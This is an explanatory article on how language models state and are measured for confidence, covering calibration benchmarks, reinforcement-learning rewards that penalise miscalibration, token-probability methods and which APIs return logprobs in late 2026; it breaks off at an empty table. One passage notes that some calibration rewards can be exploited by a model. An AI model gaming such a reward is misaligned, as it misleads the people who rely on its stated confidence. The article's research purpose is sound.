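Users usually ask for a single number. The model reasons about the Curie question, answers "Poland" and adds a confidence of 0.9. A user can also ask for several candidates, each with its own probability, such as Poland 0.9 and Russia 0.3, and these needn't add up to one. A stricter method is to ask for a full distribution. The model lists its candidates, adds "none of the above" and spreads a total probability of one over the list, so any doubt about Poland has to appear as probability on the other options. It might write Poland 0.75, Russia 0.15, France 0.04 and none of the above 0.06.

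Hedges in a model's ordinary prose, such as "I'm fairly sure", can be used instead of stated numbers, but they then have to be converted into numbers. Wang and Zhang describe three ways to convert them: look the phrase up in a table of human ratings, learn a conversion from a small set of marked answers, or have another language model judge the phrase in context. Another method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability of the word "true", which requires access to token probabilities.

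The format in which a model is asked to state its confidence can change that confidence a lot while barely changing its accuracy. Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each need facts from more than one document. When they asked for one number, the model got 26% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 0.64. When they asked for a full distribution, it got 25% right, with an error of 0.20. AUROC also rose from 0.73 to 0.80, which means the confidence scores got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and shrinking all the scores equally would not have done that.

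A model's stated confidence also depends on when the user asks for it. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the confidence a model states before it reasons from the confidence it states afterwards. Beforehand, the model has only the question, so the best it can report is how often it would succeed. Afterwards, it also has its reasoning and its answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the right confidence is 0.6. After the attempts, a perfect judge would give the six correct answers a confidence of 1 and the four wrong ones a confidence of 0. A user who wants to know whether to trust a particular answer should therefore ask after the model has given it.

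### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, using its measured accuracy as the target. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidences of models trained on human feedback were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues found the same year that models' stated confidences were too high. Both results can hold, because stated confidences can be too high and still be better calibrated than token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and cites a 2025 study by Zhiting Mei and colleagues, which found that reasoning models were also overconfident, sometimes more so after longer reasoning.

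Stated confidence has since become more informative. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4). The correlation was 0.48 for the other models. But a high correlation doesn't imply good calibration. A model whose stated confidence is 90% when it is right 60% of the time, and 80% when it is right 50% of the time, has a perfect correlation but is overconfident by 30 points in both cases.

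*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and one human. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score of any model, 0.103, almost the same as the human's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, getting 82.7% right. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what a guesser gets by being right a quarter of the time and always stating 25%. Models were also sometimes underconfident. On questions that nobody could know the answer to, they tended to state 25%, the test's floor for "I don't know", though their guesses were right far more often.

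Stated confidence is less reliable on harder tasks, including for recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that required research. When the relevant evidence was buried, the models gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100. The audit also found overconfidence, since answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 100% were right much less often than that. The share of wrong answers given with high confidence wouldn't prove this alone, because even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence will get about 100 of them wrong.

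*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) probably reports the most demanding test. A frontier model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time. Its estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved six of the 26 conjectures to which it gave 70% or more, and three of the other 61. Someone with a limited budget would do well to start with the 26. With only nine successes, however, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.1.

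Stated confidence can also be unreliable when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Lin and colleagues followed four models over tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number did. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

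Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is the best-known test on which developers report stated confidence. The evaluator asks for an answer and a confidence, and another model marks the answer. The score is a root-mean-square version of calibration error, which penalizes large gaps more heavily than the simple average does. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science that copies the procedure, writes it as

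RMS calibration error = √[ Σ (group size ÷ total) × (accuracy in group − average confidence in group)² ]

Calibration errors are usually multiplied by 100. On Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the first models tested in early 2025 had calibration errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%. By August 2025, the errors ranged from 34 to 89.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in February 2026 on the questions that don't need an image. For comparison, the fourth column below gives the calibration error each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

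| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% | Calibration error after corrections to the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 40 | 61 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 45 | 67 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 55 | 70 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 56 | 60 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 56 | 75 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30 | 66 | 70 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 73 | 80 | 63 |

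Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of these models, but its calibration error was only four points below that of a model that always states 100% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as accurate, and its error was 21 points below. Better accuracy doesn't automatically improve calibration, and developers evidently differ in how much they work on it.

The way the exam's questions were selected makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. Its organizers only considered questions that several leading models had failed, or on which they did no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets about 10% of its answers wrong when it is 90% confident, and on a test made up of only those questions, its accuracy would be zero. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably share many weaknesses with the models that were.

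The exam also contains mistakes, and a wrong answer key can make a model look overconfident when its answer is right. Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions, left 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. On the questions where they corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. They used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, which may have biased the corrections in the models' favor. But calibration errors on the whole corrected exam are still between 32 and 63, so faulty questions explain only part of the overconfidence.

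### Why the number departs from accuracy

A model produces its stated confidence as text, in the same way as the rest of its reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often they themselves are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a pattern consistent with this. People tend to state confidence in multiples of five, and so did models without reasoning in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. The argument is incomplete, though, because imitating human phrasing wouldn't by itself explain a correlation of 0.94 between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

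Post-training is a more specific cause. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets 1 for a lucky guess as well as for a solid derivation, and 0 whether it admits ignorance or makes a confident mistake. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

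Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA by reinforcement learning with the standard reward, then asked the model for its confidence. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same two scores. The base model was already badly overconfident, and the training did not correct this. On six datasets not used in training, accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

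A model's stated confidence depends on the prompt. SteerConf, one of the methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison, asks the same question under several instructions, some telling the model to be cautious and others to be confident. GPT-5-mini followed the most cautious instruction so readily that its confidence, combined across the instructions, became far too low. If an instruction can change the number that much without changing what the model has learned, a stated confidence means little unless the reader knows the prompt that produced it. An auditor should therefore fix the wording before the test, and shouldn't expect the resulting calibration to hold in a product with a different system prompt.

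### Where the model computes it

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its hidden states at the position where it writes its confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines them before and after training a model to state calibrated confidence. It concludes that the pretrained model already contains a signal about correctness, and that the training mostly changes the late layers, which turn the signal into words. After training, the model stated low confidence for most of its remaining errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. If this holds generally, the confidence stated by a model without this training poorly reflects the signal in its hidden states.

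A model's stated confidence could reflect its progress on a particular answer, or only how hard the question looks. A model that has learned that it usually gets chemistry questions wrong could state confidences that are sensible on average without access to its internal state, but those confidences would not help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

One way to test whether a model's stated confidence depends on the answer or only on the question is to collect rival answers to one question and add up their confidences. If only one of three answers can be right, the confidences should total at most 1, for example 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the confidence depended only on the question, each answer might get 0.7, for a total of 2.1. Damani and colleagues ran this test on a model they had trained to be calibrated on HotpotQA. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA and exceeded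 1 on other datasets, though by less than for the model trained with the standard reward. So the stated confidence seems to depend on the answer for the dataset used in training, and less so for others. General overconfidence would also push the totals above 1, so the test doesn't fully isolate the influence of the question.

Models also don't judge difficulty especially well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* used a test with four levels of difficulty and found that stated confidence changed too little from one level to the next. Current evidence suggests that stated confidence draws on both sources, but only partially.

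### Training a model to report its true chances

The obvious remedy is to make the confidence count. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty from the usual reward, equal to the squared error used in the Brier score. With a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

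The last term is at most zero, and it is zero only when the model states q = p, so the best policy is to report the true probability. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns 0.20. Under the standard reward, both earn 0.60.

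Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0% and receive no penalty, while a real attempt with an accurate confidence of 60% would be penalized 0.24 on average. The logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, would not work in place of the squared error. A real attempt with an accurate confidence of 50% would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0%. The squared error works because the penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1.

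Damani and colleagues trained models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so doubt was appropriate in many cases. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
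|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward, with a second model trained to rate its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the squared-error penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. The gain in AUROC matters more for a user, because it shows that the model wasn't just stating its average accuracy each time. The AUROC was still modest. The average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on HotpotQA (0.72), but did worse on the other datasets (0.60).

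Much of the improvement carried over to new subjects, but an error of 0.21 is large. Answers with a stated confidence of 80% might be right 60% of the time, or less. A model trained on mathematics problems instead had an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a confidence estimate on a particular set of questions, so some loss of this kind is to be expected. A confidence estimate that matches accuracy on one set can be wrong on a harder one even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

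Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of reasoning about uncertainty. Training with the new reward evidently improves calibration much more than prompting a model to consider its uncertainty. When they prompted the model trained with the standard reward to analyze its doubts before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 without writing this analysis and 0.03 with it.

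Later work has looked for weaknesses in the method. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which concerns agents that use tools, notes that a right answer with a confidence of 0 earns the same reward as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which may make learning unstable. If the penalty is multiplied by one third, the worst right answer earns 0.67 and the best wrong one earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out in general which rewards a model can exploit. It also notes that Damani and colleagues tried some exploitable rewards but didn't show concrete evidence of exploitation on practical datasets, so this danger may be mostly theoretical so far.

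A more practical limit of stating confidence as text is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs the model produces. If the model nearly always writes 0.95, training rarely shows what reward 0.4 would have received. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines this problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that even after calibration training, the stated numbers cluster on a few values, which the model gives to right and wrong answers alike. Its alternative, CREDO, computes confidence inside the model as a continuous quantity that training can adjust directly. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the number in the text but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

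Only a developer can do any of this training. An outsider benefits if the deployed model has had it, but can't tell whether it has from a single stated confidence. With text alone, the only available check is to measure the model's calibration on questions with known answers from the relevant subject, and this has to be repeated when the model changes.

### Stated confidence against sampling

Wang and Zhang provide the broadest comparison of methods that need only text. They tested 24 of them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using four datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA have open-ended questions, and those in CoQA come from conversations about a passage. The fourth dataset was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They used 500 questions from each dataset, plus another 50 for tuning. Methods that rely on sampling drew five answers per question at temperature 1,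 and GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers.

The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and open-ended dataset. For the sampled versions of stated confidence, Wang and Zhang asked the model each question five times, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the stated confidences within each group.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One number, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 |
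| Two candidates, asked once | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Full distribution, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Hedging words, asked once | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| One number, five samples | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Two candidates, five samples | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Full distribution, five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Hedging words, five samples | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DiNCo (hybrid) | 0.82 | 0.13 |
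| SteerConf (hybrid) | 0.83 | 0.16 |

A full distribution stated in one request did about as well as semantic entropy from five samples, so it suits a user on a budget. AUROC is the fairer comparison here, because the calibration error of semantic entropy depends on how Wang and Zhang converted it into a probability. Combining stated confidence with sampling beat either one alone, so the two seem to capture different information. Hedging words did worst among the stated confidences in both settings.

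The hybrids combine the signals in more elaborate ways. Models give high confidence to answers that contradict each other, so DiNCo asks for confidences in several rival answers and divides the leading answer's confidence by the total if the total is above 1. If a model gives Poland 0.9, Russia 0.6 and France 0.3, the total is 1.8 and Poland's adjusted confidence is 0.5. DiNCo then averages this with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. If seven out of ten agree, the final confidence is 0.6. SteerConf multiplies the average confidence under its different instructions by a measure of how steady that confidence is and by the share of the most common answer.

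More elaborate methods don't always work better. A method in which several copies of the model discuss their answers had an AUROC of 0.79, lower than asking the model for a single confidence number five times. Wang and Zhang suggest that copies with the right answer sometimes switched to the majority's wrong one. Methods that compare the model's chains of reasoning step by step did even worse, probably because two sound arguments for the same answer can have few steps in common.

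TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so its results help show whether a method can detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.69 there. Asking the model for two candidate answers with a probability for each scored 0.80 with one request and 0.85 with five. The best score, 0.86, came from T3, which has the model argue for each option in turn before it assigns probabilities. So a model can express doubt about an answer that it would give every time. The multiple-choice format helps by showing the model the alternatives, which open-ended questions don't do.

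No method ranked answers best on every dataset or for every model. Among the open-ended datasets, the sampled distribution ranked best on TriviaQA, SteerConf on HotpotQA and DiNCo on CoQA. Among the models, SteerConf ranked best for both Qwen models, the sampled distribution for DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sampled candidates for GPT-5-mini. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. For example, GPT-5-mini got only about 22 of its 500 CoQA answers wrong when it stated one number, and with so few errors an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06.

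Differences in calibration between methods can be too large to be due to chance. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right about 96% of the time, and taking one confidence number from a single request gave a calibration error of 0.01. SteerConf, which had the highest average AUROC on open-ended questions, had an error of 0.44 on the same model and dataset because its instruction to be cautious lowered the model's stated confidence too much.

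## What do token probabilities add, and which APIs still return them?

Repeated sampling takes many requests, and a model's stated confidence changes with the prompt. If an API returns token probabilities, a user gets another kind of evidence from a single request. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities to write its answer. Token probabilities are also more precise than counts from repeated sampling. Measuring a probability of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 samples, and an answer with a probability of 0.001 probably won't appear in any of them. If the answers are one token long, a single list of logprobs can show both probabilities.

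### Scoring a whole answer

The sequence probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its sequence probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. Papers often use the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

−log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051 = 0.38

A higher value means more uncertainty. To correct for the low products that long answers get, the length-normalized form takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, where *T* is the number of tokens:

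p(y | x)^(1/T) = 0.684^(1/3) = 0.88

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, subtract this value from one to get an uncertainty score, here 0.12. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the original value, here 1.13.

Normalizing for length creates a different problem. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Poland" as six tokens, with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five and 0.5 for "Poland". The sequence probability is 0.48, which reflects the model's doubt about the only word that matters. But the length-normalized score is 0.88, the same as for the three-token answer above, because the five high-probability tokens raise the average.

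### Many ways to say Poland

A model can assign a high probability to a fact and still give a low probability to any one way of stating it. Suppose it gives 0.40 to "Poland", 0.30 to "Marie Curie was born in Poland", 0.20 to "She was born in Poland" and 0.10 to wrong answers. The replies naming Poland total 0.90, but the most likely one scores only 0.40. If the answer to another question is a year, which has one usual form, and the model gives its top answer 0.60, sequence probability would rank that year above Poland despite Poland's higher total. Length normalization doesn't fix this, because it raises the six-token sentence from 0.30 to 0.82 and leaves the one-word answer at 0.40, although both state the same fact.

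Some versions of semantic entropy sample several answers and add up the probabilities of those with the same meaning. Other methods need only one answer and identify which of its tokens carry the meaning.

Token weighting gives important tokens more influence. In a 2023 method by Jinhao Duan and colleagues, a token's weight depends on how much the answer's meaning changes when the token is removed. If "Poland" gets a weight of 0.9 and the other five tokens share the remaining 0.1, the weighted geometric mean for the six-token sentence falls from 0.88 to 0.54, which is close to the model's actual confidence in the answer.

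Claim-level scoring is meant for longer texts, where one reply can contain both true and false statements. Ekaterina Fadeeva and colleagues published one such method, claim-conditioned probability, in 2024.

1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims and matches each claim to its tokens.
2. For each token, the method looks at the likeliest alternatives and uses an entailment model to sort them. Some alternatives keep the claim's meaning, some contradict it, and some change the subject.
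3. It drops the alternatives that change the subject, and divides the probability of those that keep the meaning by the total for those that remain.
4. It multiplies the results over the tokens of the claim.

Suppose the alternatives after "Marie Curie was born in" are "Poland" at 0.50, "Warsaw" at 0.20, "1867" at 0.20 and "Russia" at 0.10. We count "Warsaw" with "Poland" because the two are consistent, and leave out "1867" because it answers a different question. The adjusted probability is (0.50 + 0.20) ÷ (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.875, compared with the raw 0.50. This calculation needs the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write, so it works only if the API returns logprobs for the alternatives as well as the chosen token.

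### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way around the wording problem. The researchers showed a model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read the probability of "True", a score called P(True). The model chooses between the same two options however the original answer was worded, so different phrasings no longer split the probability. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.63 and "False" 0.27, with the remainder on other tokens, a user can rescale the two to get a P(True) of 0.63 ÷ 0.90 = 0.70.

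Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, math word problems and programming. Larger models were better at judging their own answers, and their probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included examples of the task. The models also judged an answer more accurately when the prompt included several other answers they had sampled.

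The same paper describes a separate predictor of whether a model knows the answer to a question, called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the training target, so 21 correct answers gave a target of 0.7. They then trained an extra output on the model to predict this share from the question alone. A predictor trained on trivia partly generalized to other subjects, but its calibration was worse there. Its estimate rose when the prompt included a useful hint for a math problem or a document containing the answer.

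P(True) needs only token probabilities, so an outsider could compute it through any API that returns logprobs. P(IK) requires training an addition to the model, which normally means having access to the weights.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

The encouraging results of 2022 came mainly from models that had only learned to predict text. That training rewards calibrated probabilities. Suppose the next token is "Poland" in 60% of comparable texts and something else in 40%. If the model gives "Poland" a probability of *q*, its expected loss is

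−0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Reinforcement learning pulls in another direction. If "Poland" has a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1 and the alternative has a 40% chance, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving far from its pretrained version, which keeps the probabilities from going all the way to one.

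Early measurements fit this account. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before post-training and 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues also found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. If two options have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, that temperature lowers the first to 0.76. A user with both options' logprobs can do this calculation without controlling the API's temperature. Like any change of scale, this adjustment can correct calibration but does not change AUROC.

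More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. At every size they compared, the post-trained models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC, for both token probabilities and stated confidence.

The two findings may not conflict, because they concern different quantities. The GPT-4 figures are for the probability of an answer option. Tao and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the whole response, and their prompt asked for brief reasoning and an answer. A model without post-training may also handle such a prompt badly. An auditor can't assume that post-training always harms or always improves the calibration of token probabilities, and has to measure it on the model in question.

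### Probabilities against words

Tao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 80 models from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. All of them answered MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Each model gave its reasoning, an answer and a confidence in one response, and the study compared three scores:

- the length-normalized probability of the response
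- the confidence the model stated as a number
- the confidence implied by hedges such as "probably", as rated by another language model.

The hedges gave the best calibration and the best AUROC overall. A model's accuracy did not reliably predict either measure. GPT-4.1 was accurate but badly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate but had more reliable uncertainty estimates. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, often did little better than guessing. Reasoning models did better than others, and their proportion of highly overconfident predictions was more than 20% lower.

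There are two reasons to doubt that hedges work best in general. In Wang and Zhang's tests on open-ended questions, hedges came last among the kinds of stated confidence. And Tao and colleagues found that, for small models, hedges succeeded partly because the score detected badly formed responses. These models often ignored the instructions, and the rating model scored the resulting responses as uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong.

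The study's token-probability score was also averaged over the whole response, so it barely reflected the model's uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a response has 100 reasoning tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, followed by one answer letter. The length-normalized score is 0.901 if the letter has a probability of 1, and 0.895 if it has a probability of 0.5. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well the probability of the answer letter alone would measure uncertainty.

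Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared four methods on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at a temperature of 0.7. The methods were stated confidence, sequence probability, agreement among samples, and CoCoA, which Roman Vashurin and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. CoCoA multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average disagreement with *M* other samples:

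CoCoA uncertainty = −log p(y | x) × (1/M) × Σ (1 − similarity of y to sample i)

For the three-token answer above, the first factor is 0.38. If seven of ten samples match the answer completely and three don't match at all, the second factor is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.11. Multiplying the factors helps with the wording problem. If an answer has a low probability only because it can be worded in many ways, the other samples will agree with its meaning, so its uncertainty stays near zero. But CoCoA also misses consistent errors, because complete agreement gives zero uncertainty however improbable the answer was. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could take the larger of the two uncertainties instead, which would accept fewer doubtful answers but leave more questions unanswered.

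The table gives AUROC followed by calibration error. Most entries are based on about 500 questions, but most of those for one stated number are based on about 1,000. SQuAD has fewer questions in every column. CoCoA used ten samples, and the other sampling methods used five.

| Dataset | One stated number | Five stated numbers | Agreement | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.65 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.17 | – | 0.67 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.16 |
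| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.57 / 0.12 | 0.75 / 0.11 | 0.76 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.17 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.55 / 0.34 | 0.74 / 0.15 | – | 0.84 / 0.10 | 0.79 / 0.08 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall, but the AUROCs support this only weakly. CoCoA led sequence probability by 0.014 on BoolQ and 0.008 on SQuAD, both less than the standard error of a single AUROC, which is roughly 0.03. The two tied on TriviaQA, and sequence probability led by 0.05 on GSM8K. CoCoA had the lower calibration error on three datasets, but this depends on how the study converted both scores into confidences. It arbitrarily set the lowest uncertainty in each dataset to a confidence of 1 and the 98th percentile to 0. On BoolQ, this gave sequence probability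 an average confidence of 59%, although the model was right 79% of the time.

Sequence probability needs only one request, and it had a higher AUROC on every dataset than the methods that used five samples. However, at least one of the five-sample methods had a lower calibration error on three of the four datasets. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 61% for the answers that sequence probability scored and about 50% for those with a stated confidence, so the methods were evaluated on different answers. The model is also small, and its stated confidence was unusually poor, averaging 99% on GSM8K when only 65% of its answers were right. Larger models state much more informative confidences, so sequence probability may have less of an advantage with them.

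### After a long chain of reasoning

Sequence probability works best when the model answers directly. For a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer is p(y | x, r), which is conditional on one particular chain of reasoning *r*. If the chain ends with "so she was born in Poland", the answer "Poland" will have a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains conclude Poland and 40% conclude Russia, and after each chain the model assigns 0.99 to that chain's conclusion and 0.01 to the other country. A user who makes one request sees 0.99 either way, but the overall probability that the model will answer Poland is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60. The user needs repeated samples to detect this uncertainty because it comes from which chain the model happens to generate.

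The total probability of a chain of reasoning is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer. A chain of 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about 10⁻²³, mostly because the same thought can be worded in many ways. In principle, the probabilities at the few points where the reasoning could have gone differently would be more informative, but companies often hide the reasoning.

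Damani and colleagues found that the average probability of the answer's tokens after reasoning was still informative on HotpotQA, though less so on other datasets. A user can also exclude the chain of reasoning by sending only the question and answer in a new request, with reasoning turned off, and reading P(True). This measures a quick judgment of the answer, which may miss errors that only careful reasoning would find.

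### What the companies return in late 2026

OpenAI's chat API reference lists one setting that returns the logprob of each output token and another that also returns up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, developers should remove both unless reasoning effort is set to "none". This rules out logprobs, like temperature, for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason. The guide implies that GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna return logprobs when reasoning is off. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra probably follows the same rule as GPT-6 Astra, but that is a guess.

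Users' reports fit the official rule, but they also show that support varies by model and by request. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that the original GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1 and several later models returned the logprob of the chosen token. But when another user requested two or more alternatives, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An auditor who plans to use claim-level scoring should therefore test the exact request first.

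Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for logprobs without returning an error, and the logprobs field in the response is always empty. The page directs developers to Anthropic's own API for some other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for logprobs, which suggests that they aren't available there either.

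Google has moved from promoting logprobs to withdrawing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025, with up to 20 alternatives per token. In its example, Gemini classifies the sentiment of a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as neutral with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of 0.98. Dong recommends accepting a classification only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, which makes sense only if someone has checked how well the probabilities are calibrated.

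Gemini 3.X models no longer return log probabilities, according to a reply that appears to come from Google staff. The reply, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, answered a question about whether their absence on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug, and said it was "WAI" ("working as intended"). In an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of the Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews reported that requests that had worked until that day were failing. Google's *Content generation parameters* page still had a section on log probabilities in December 2025, but the July 2026 version does not.

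According to the same thread, logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though users in other threads had seen them fail there too. Since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so a new auditor can't rely on those models. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. In its migration guide, Google tells developers to remove temperature and several other settings but doesn't mention logprobs. Gemini 4 probably doesn't return them, since the 3.X models don't.

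| Models | Logprobs in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
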